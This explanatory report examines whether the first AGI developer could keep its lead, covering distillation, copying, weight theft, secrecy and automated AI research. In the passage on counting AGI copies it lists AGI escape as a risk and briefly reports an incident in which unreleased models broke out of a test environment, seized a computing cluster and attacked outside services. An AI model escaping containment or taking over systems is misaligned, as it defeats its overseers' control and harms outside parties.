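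By late November, OpenAI also had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models held the top two places on Epoch AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 206 tasks from fields where the researchers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and AI research itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they considered it bad at software engineering. They called Google's new Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but overrated. Twelve weeks after Astra's release, Google had still not taken the lead on GDPx, but OpenAI was holding it with a newer model than the one from September.

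If compute grows 4.5-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, a 67-day head start corresponds to about a 1.6-fold gap in effective compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025. The close match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Fable 5.2.

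## How followers close a gap without matching the compute

Premise 3 is that no rival can reach the first AGI's capability with much less compute. A follower could prove it wrong by inventing better methods than the leader has, copying the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's model. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined how much each approach could help a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catch up. It judged each by whether it would help the follower much more than the leader, since a gain that both share leaves the gap unchanged.

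That test is too strict for a follower that only wants to match the first AGI. A discovery that everyone shares lets followers with smaller budgets reach that fixed target, so it counts against premise 3 even if it fails Epoch AI's test.

### Inventing better methods

A developer with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that use less compute, and its failed experiments cost less because its training runs are smaller. DeepSeek, for example, invented MLA, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less compute. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) credits DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning rather than to copying.

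Epoch AI still expects the leaders to invent more, because testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of compute. The leaders also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. The most important inventions so far have come from companies with plenty of chips. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and OpenAI built the first reasoning models. The transformer also saves more compute in larger runs, so it helped the leaders most even after everyone had it.

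So this route fails the test and may even favour the leader. But Google and OpenAI are rivals, and a record of inventions by companies with plenty of compute doesn't protect either from the other.

### Copying the leader's methods

Ideas leave a company when researchers change jobs or gossip, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a method from very little information. For example, in late 2020 Google DeepMind showed results from AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but described the design only in outline. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without seeing the details. On a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

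RoseTTAFold was a quick copy of AlphaFold 2, but it may not have taken less compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. However, the team used 64 V100 chips for four weeks. At 30% utilisation and the V100's usual peak speed, that comes to 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice AlphaFold 2's compute. Epoch AI's estimate is right only if the team's software used a much slower mode of the chip.

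Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1's training compute was about a tenth of Epoch AI's very rough estimate for o1. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic method about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer. Anthropic also didn't get the method's full benefit right away, since its rapid gains on Epoch AI's capability index began only about a year after OpenAI's.

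These cases suggest that a rival with enough chips could learn the method behind the first AGI in a few months. Epoch AI doubts that copying would help a rival short of chips as much. Even a follower that knows the method on the day of release needs perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research. Large developers also learn from small ones, especially when the small ones publish their models.

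One study cited by Epoch AI measured how much companies gain from each other's research. It found that a 10% rise in research spending by companies with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2 to 3%. Market value is a poor proxy for compute, but an effect of that size is far too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word now usually means collecting a stronger model's answers and training a weaker model to predict them. Anyone who can use the stronger model can do this.

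DeepSeek used its R1 model to generate about 800,000 examples, then trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them. The table shows some of the results (AIME is a maths competition for school students).

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
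| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. The savings differ so much between the two tests that one benchmark is not enough to judge distillation.

The distillation took very little compute. The examples contained about 4 billion tokens, and by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. This excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the Qwen models. A follower still has to pretrain a capable model or find an open one to start from.

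Distillation saves less when the goal is a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one part of the training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI distils its small models from its large ones, and the small models probably have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do noticeably worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

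Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation helps followers more than leaders and narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. A threefold saving in compute would bring a rival to the first AGI's level about five months sooner if, each year, the rival's compute grows 4.5-fold and its methods become three times as efficient.

#### Where distillation weakens

A model stores knowledge in its parameters, so a small model can hold less, however good its teacher is. In the table, the 7-billion-parameter model scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA. The smallest model's GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad range of abilities.

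Skills that a model learns by trial and error are also hard to pass on. An AI agent repairing software has to notice when a repair fails and try something else. The teacher's transcripts show how the teacher recovered from its own mistakes, but the student will make different ones. So the student has to practise by itself, which takes compute and many realistic tasks.

The teacher model can help with reinforcement learning too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could serve as rewards for training another model. Developers can also have a strong model write the practice tasks. Such help saves developers human labour and some research, but they still need chips to run their own model through its many attempts at the tasks.

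### The dispute over Chinese developers

Anthropic had found those accounts while investigating three Chinese developers. In February 2026, it accused them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers went through resellers. The token estimates below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax.

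| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with the R1 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times as many |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9 times as many |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Less than half as many |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

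This is fairly specific evidence that the companies collected the outputs, but it doesn't show how much the outputs improved their models. Anthropic writes that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but its figures can't establish that, least of all for DeepSeek. Anthropic also competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the claim.

The argument became political in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and threatened sanctions, according to Fedasiuk.

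Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, too little time to research, distill, train and release a frontier model. If the dates are right, Moonshot can't have built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs. It could still have used some of them in a last round of post-training, or used outputs from older Claude models.

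*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar complaint in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), and added that many American companies distil Chinese models. Fedasiuk agrees that they do, and thinks the United States should punish the fraud rather than distillation itself.

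In September, Anthropic made a different kind of accusation, this time naming Moonshot and DeepSeek. It alleged that Chinese developers had passed their customers' questions to Claude through fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). If so, some customers who thought they were judging a Chinese model were actually judging Claude.

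#### The House committees' report

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee found in their *Joint Investigation Report* (20 November 2026) that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed company documents. This evidence can show how American companies use Chinese models, but not how Chinese developers trained them. On the copying, the two Republican chairmen write that federal investigations found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, much as Anthropic had described. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

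In their foreword, the chairmen mix this evidence with advocacy. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove, and accuse Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. The committees want the government to support American open models and penalise illicit extraction. Those policies may be sensible, but the arguments for them don't show what share of Chinese progress came from copying.

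#### How much of the progress came from copying

Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a repeating cycle of copying and release explains this steady lag better than independent research does. However, we would also expect a steady lag without any copying if Chinese developers had less compute than the leaders but their compute grew at the same rate.

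Others think copying matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes training on frontier models' outputs as a very good way to get a model started on reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Brookings also thinks distillation improves models only to a limited extent, and Fedasiuk expects that ending it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

The effect of a cut-off would differ between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack good data, whereas developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. To work, a cut-off would also have to cover nearly everyone. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's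 model.

### Stolen weights

Unlike the routes above, stealing the leader's weights (the final values of the model's parameters) lets a follower skip training entirely. If a rival steals the first AGI two months after the leader finishes it, the leader's monopoly lasts little more than two months, however large the training run was.

The thief still needs chips to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 20 terabytes and would fill the memory of 250 H100s. A leader with a million of these chips could hold 4,000 copies, and a thief with 100,000 could hold 400. Each copy can work on many requests at once, but the thief can still do only about a tenth as much work as the leader. Even developers that build their own models run into this limit. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of compute, according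 to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Improving the model takes compute as well. The stolen weights are a single version, and the leader goes on to train the next one. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would soon fall behind again unless it could keep stealing. It might also lack the training data, the software and the staff who know why earlier attempts failed. But it could train its own models on the stolen model's outputs without the risk of having its account closed. A thief with as much compute as the leader could keep pace after a single theft, which could end the leader's head start for good.

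In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) gives two reasons to take the possibility seriously. Many AI developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and their business often depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

### If the owner keeps the first AGI private

If the owner of the first AGI doesn't let outsiders use it, rivals can't get its outputs. Milder measures don't achieve this because, as Fedasiuk notes, even a legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Barring outsiders also stops rivals from using the AGI for their own research, which could be worth more to them than its answers. A company that sells an AI researcher's time would struggle to keep competitors from buying it under false names.

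The table shows how many months secrecy might add. The rival starts with a tenth of the compute that the first AGI required, and its compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Training on the AGI's outputs cuts the compute the rival needs to a third, as in the earlier example.

| Better methods available to the rival | With the AGI's outputs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| All new methods (threefold gain a year) | 6 | 11 |
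| Public methods only (1.9-fold) | 7 | 13 |
| None | 10 | 18 |

If the owner hides both the model and its methods, this rival needs 13 months instead of 6, mostly because it can no longer use the model's outputs. Secrecy could therefore make a head start long enough to satisfy premise 2 when it would otherwise be too short.

A rival with as much compute as the leader has less use for a cheaper training run. It mainly needs the method, which is harder to hide than the model. Researchers still change jobs, and once the owner announces an AGI, everyone knows that one is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the first four-minute mile. Other developers may put far more effort into a problem after someone has solved it. RoseTTAFold's builders had little more than AlphaFold 2's results and an outline of its method.

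Rivals can also narrow the gap without distillation. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, a model near the frontier, without any distillation and with very little AI-generated data, according to the LessWrong discussion *Do your capabilities homework*. Theft remains possible. A secret AGI would be a more valuable target, but fewer people and machines would have access to it.

Keeping the AGI secret costs its owner income. For every $44 billion of sales it gives up, the owner has to finance a gigawatt of data centre in some other way. Competitors that sell their models would collect some of that money and buy chips with it. At first, though, secrecy frees chips for research. A company that uses half its compute to serve users, as OpenAI did in 2025, could roughly double its research compute by no longer serving them.

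Few companies could afford to do that for long. An owner would more likely keep the AGI for its own staff and sell weaker models, specialised tools, or finished products such as software. Finished products reveal the least about how the AGI works. If the owner sells any general model, a rival can train its own model on the outputs and would gradually learn some of what the owner was trying to hide.

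Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how long secrecy might work. Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026 because it could find and exploit security flaws. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. So withholding the model kept this ability scarce for only about five months. Z.ai may have had help from other American models, since Anthropic was selling Fable 5 by July. Trends for Chinese models suggest a longer lag in general ability, about 9 to 11 months.

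## Whether a lead grows once AI does the research

An owner that keeps the first AGI for its own staff can use it to develop a better one. Premise 4 is that the leader uses its head start to pull further ahead, and automated research is the most direct way to do that. How well it works depends on how many copies of the AGI the leader can run and whether a shortage of researchers is the main limit on AI research.

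### How many copies the owner can run

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, estimates how many copies of a finished AGI could run on the chips that trained it. It divides the available computing power by the amount one copy needs.

The post describes an earlier calculation of this kind by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson assumed that GPT-4's training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so its chips did about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token. Davidson put GPT-4 at about 500 billion parameters, or 10¹² operations per token, so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. He counted 10 tokens a second as one person's output, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at once.

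The size of the model drops out of this calculation, because training takes six operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes two:

copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

If a model is trained on ten times as much text in the same time, its owner can then run ten times as many copies of it, regardless of the model's size.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an AGI needs 10 tokens a second to match a person. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they take one useful step. If an AGI needs 1,000 tokens a second, the number of copies falls from 300,000 to 3,000. Other estimates are much higher. Amodei expects millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Aschenbrenner expects perhaps 100 million human equivalents, because he thinks efficiency gains will keep the cost of running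 the best models about flat. For comparison, *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people are behind current AI progress.

An objection to all these counts is that they may not stay true for long. They describe a period in which the owner is the only one with the AGI and has only its own chips. Four things can end that period:

- the AGI escapes and copies itself to other computers
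- someone leaks or steals it
- another developer reinvents it
- the owner earns enough to rent or buy other people's chips

Escape is no longer far-fetched. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. But an escaped AGI wouldn't necessarily work for a rival. Theft and reinvention would help rivals directly, though the record so far suggests reinvention takes months. Buying up chips would strengthen the owner. If an AGI earns more from a chip than any other user can, its owner can outbid everyone as soon as existing contracts allow. Escape, theft and reinvention therefore threaten the lead, while buying up chips would make the first count too low.

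*Counting AGIs* also considers an "AI coldsnap", in which capabilities stay near the human level for years. A government pause or a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips could cause one. In a coldsnap, the owner of the most chips has the most AI workers, but its system stops improving while rivals approach the same level. Premise 4 would then fail for capability, even if the owner grew very rich.

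### Turning months into years of progress

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its AGI makes its research five times as fast. By the time a rival has its own AGI six months later, the leader has made as much progress as 30 months would have brought at the old pace. If the rival's research then becomes five times as fast too, the lead in capability stays five times as large as it was at the start, but the rival still needs six months to cover it.

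| Research speed | 2-month head start | 6-month head start | 12-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 4 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| 5 times normal | 10 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 25 times normal | 4 years | 12.5 years | 25 years |

Only the last entry reaches the 20 to 30 year lead that Aschenbrenner ascribes to the coalition in the Gulf War. The table also assumes the rival learns nothing from the leader's faster research. If leaks doubled the rival's pace while it was still behind, the rival would reach AGI in three months instead of six, and the gap would be 15 months of ordinary progress instead of 30.

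The gap can keep widening if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses a number called r that decides this. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. New ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice the efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

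2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. Above r = 1 progress speeds up, and below it progress slows down. The article cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and at 1.9 it takes 28% less.

With r = 1.9 and a first doubling that takes six months, the leader finishes its eighth doubling just before month 20. A rival six months behind has then finished only three. The leader's advantage has grown from a factor of two, when it finished its first doubling, to a factor of nearly 30. The rival would still reach the leader's current level in six months, if the leader did nothing with its advantage in the meantime. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and a six-month lead would give the leader a smaller and smaller advantage.

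These numbers rest on little data, and they assume that AI research needs nothing except researchers and the chips to run them on.

### The shortage of compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled a company whose pool of research talent grows a thousandfold, with every AI researcher as good as the best human ones, while its compute stays the same. In the model, progress becomes only 25 times as fast. The group adds that OpenAI spends about six times as much on compute as on staff, so OpenAI seems to think compute is scarcer.

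A larger staff helps more if researchers can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows what 1,000 times as many researchers would achieve with no additional compute, assuming researchers and compute start out equally important.

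| σ | Increase in research speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

The AI Futures Project's figure of 25 is close to the result for σ = 1, but it could easily be too high. If compute matters three times as much as staff, the 32 in the table falls to less than 6.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In the main model, compute and researchers are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for experiments near the size of the largest training runs, σ is about zero. Neither answer is firm, because the data on research compute and wages are thin. The models differ on whether small experiments are enough. Some of the most valuable improvements so far have had their full effect only at large scale, which is a reason to take the second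 answer seriously.

Compute can also run short in other ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute for experiments from the compute for running AI researchers and for training the next model, and lists human labour and data as other possible limits. A company has to divide its chips among these three uses of compute, so running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

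A shortage of compute slows the leader down, but it doesn't help a rival with fewer chips. If experiments limit progress, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute can do a fifth of the experiments, and it can't make up for this by hiring smarter people. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that a compute advantage turns into an algorithmic one. That advantage depends on a company's total compute, and the size of the first AGI's training run hardly matters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nearly equal totals at the end of 2025. If one of them built AGI with a training run three times the size of the other's largest, the other could still run about as many experiments, and about as many copies of its own AGI once it had one.

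### What automated research had achieved by late 2026

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks until the end of October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main one. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

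Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

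The estimate is less certain than its interval implies. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including the models of all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thinks that its rivals don't yet know all the reasons for its speed.

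Suppose a leader's research became twice as fast while a rival's became only 1.4 times as fast. The leader would then gain about seven months of ordinary progress on the rival every year. No company has publicly pulled ahead at that rate. In late November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models still held the top two places on Epoch AI's index. According to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration across the field as of August.

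#### Good at experiments, weaker at judgment

AI research takes engineering, to build and run experiments, and what researchers call taste, to decide which ones are worth running. Engineering is well on the way to being automated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's latest tests and warn that progress is getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the tests include much longer tasks than before and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. According to IFP, Anthropic's models are now significantly better at speeding up the training of an AI model than people given the same amount of time.

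Taste seems to be improving too, though IFP considers the evidence less clear. Anthropic found that over eight months its models rapidly became good at open-ended tasks from its technical staff that require coming up with several approaches and choosing among them. On an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers managed 23% in about the same time. Better taste would ease the shortage of compute. If a model chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, that would help about as much as doubling the number of chips.

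The models do much worse when they have to decide what is worth doing. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company with 300,000 such AI researchers would still depend on a few human researchers to choose its direction, and its rivals have such people too.

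Forecasts of full automation differ by several years. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have named 2028, while a simple METR model projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving systems less than a year away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

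### When a head start feeds on itself

Sytsma's model for RAND is the most detailed attempt to work out when a lead in AI grows by itself. Of its three gaps between the leading and the following economy, X is the one in the quality of their AI, Z the one in how widely they use it, and H the one in hardware. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

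dX/dt = φ + λx·X + β·min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μ·Y + λh·H

The first term in each line is the head start, a temporary advantage that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. The three λs describe how a gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the follower catches up through imitation and its own efforts. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves every five years. A positive λx means better AI helps build still better AI, so the gap in quality widens by itself.

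The other terms connect the gaps. Wider use improves the technology at a rate β, because developers learn from it, but only up to the level of use the hardware can support. Better technology leads to wider use at a rate ρ. The term with τ slows the spread of AI when use exceeds what the hardware can support. Y is the gap in income per person, which grows with quality and use, and μ is how readily the leader turns additional income into hardware.

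After the head start has faded, the lead grows if any one of these loops is strong enough.

| Loop | Condition for a growing lead | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI | λx > 0 | Everywhere |
| Use improves AI, which widens use | β × ρ > λx × λz | When hardware is plentiful |
| Income buys hardware, which allows more use | β × μ > λx × (λh + μ) | When hardware is scarce |

The conditions in the last two rows matter when λx is negative. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each halve in about three and a half years if left alone, which corresponds to λx = λz = −0.2. Then λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the lead grows even though each gap would close on its own. Scarce hardware can protect a leader in the same way, because the follower has less income and can't afford the hardware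 it needs to catch up.

#### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. Investment follows productivity quickly in half of the runs ("fast capital") and slowly in the other half. Sytsma paid special attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. For that to happen when the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

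| Length of head start | Lead fades, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | Hundredfold, fast capital | Hundredfold, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs, whether the head start lasts three months or two years. A longer head start makes the outcome more extreme only in the runs where the lead grows.

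The equations are linear, apart from the kinks where hardware becomes scarce, so doubling the initial logarithmic gap doubles it at every later time. Only the parameters determine whether it shrinks or grows. If the gap grows by a factor of e every five years, a leader that starts 1% ahead has about 1.7 times the follower's level after 20 years, while one that starts about 11% ahead (a logarithmic gap of 0.1) has around 235 times the follower's level. Both leads grow without limit in the model, but only the larger would look decisive by then. In the runs where the lead grew but did not reach a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only 30% higher after 20 years.

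A linear model therefore can't be used to test whether a lead becomes permanent once it is large enough. Sytsma points out that followers might try harder as the gap widens, in which case some leads that grow forever in the model would instead level off at a very large size.

#### Why so many of the leads grow

Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold outcomes, or 96%. Reinvested income drove 80 of the others, and learning from use drove two. These shares reflect the ranges sampled more than the likely future. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of the draws, and every positive value makes the lead grow. The lead fades in about 21% of all runs, more than half of the 37.5% in which technology doesn't improve itself. For someone who thinks self-improvement is unlikely, the results are therefore close to an even split between fading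 and growing leads.

The upper end of the range also assumes part of what premise 4 is supposed to show. Sytsma starts from estimates that automated research makes software progress three to six times as fast, and takes four as a typical value. Software progress at the recent rate is about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms. Half of it is assumed to matter for the quality of AI, and a quarter of the speed-up is assumed to survive as a gap after the follower has learned what it can:

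0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This applies if only the leader has automated research. Among companies, the leader would probably be the only one for some months, but the model holds λx constant for 20 years.

A follower has less time to act when technology improves itself. The hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open in those cases, and longer otherwise. Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware once the leader has five times the follower's income. The strongest version of these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement but in only 12% of the cases with it.

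The model describes income in whole economies and doesn't include the size of training runs. A leading bloc could contain several companies that keep overtaking one another. The model supports premise 4 as a possibility for a country, but it doesn't show that the company with the largest run would be the one to benefit.

### How large a lead would have to be

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how long rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. To answer that, Gan has to say how much of a lead a country would gain by cheating, and how much would be enough.

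Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only about three of those months. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

The follower is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, because it has been getting most of its progress from the leader's ideas and these run out as it gets closer. With a constant pace of its own research, the time it needs is

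T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that closes each month through the spread of ideas, and u is how much of the follower's progress came from those ideas compared with its own work. Gan takes the 6- and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and derives the other values from them, so the model isn't evidence for them. These figures imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

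In Gan's model δ is about 10.6% a month, so the spread of ideas would halve a gap in six and a half months if nothing else happened. At the fastest rate in Sytsma's simulations, halving it would take 2.3 years. The two models measure capability differently, but rivals have so far copied methods at speeds closer to Gan's. If the gap in quality in Sytsma's model closed as quickly as the gap in Gan's, a lead would grow only if β × ρ exceeded about 0.29 for a typical λz. The average draw is 0.25, so many of the leads that grow through learning from use would fade instead.

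#### A breakout between equals

Now suppose that two countries of equal capability both pause, and one secretly resumes. It is ahead at once, but a lead of a few days would hardly decide anything. Gan assumes that the breakout becomes decisive when the secret programme has covered as much ground as a programme at full speed covers in its first Δ months. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a programme that starts later covers the same ground faster. If it starts after *d* months of pause, the other country has this long to respond:

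(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every year. In Gan's main example, an agreement works only while each country has at least 6.9 months to respond. With less time, catching a cheat would take more monitoring than the countries would be willing to pay for.

| Decisive lead (Δ) | Time to respond at the start | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months of pause | Agreement works until |
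|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | Never |
| 9 months | 9.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 | Month 22.8 |

Gan doesn't estimate which of these rows is right, but the equations show how much capability each row represents. The first six months at full speed cover only about 10% of the distance from automated engineering to superhuman science, and the first twelve cover 29%. A country that needs a 12-month lead to prevail therefore needs to cover that 29%, which it could do in less than four months after a two-year pause.

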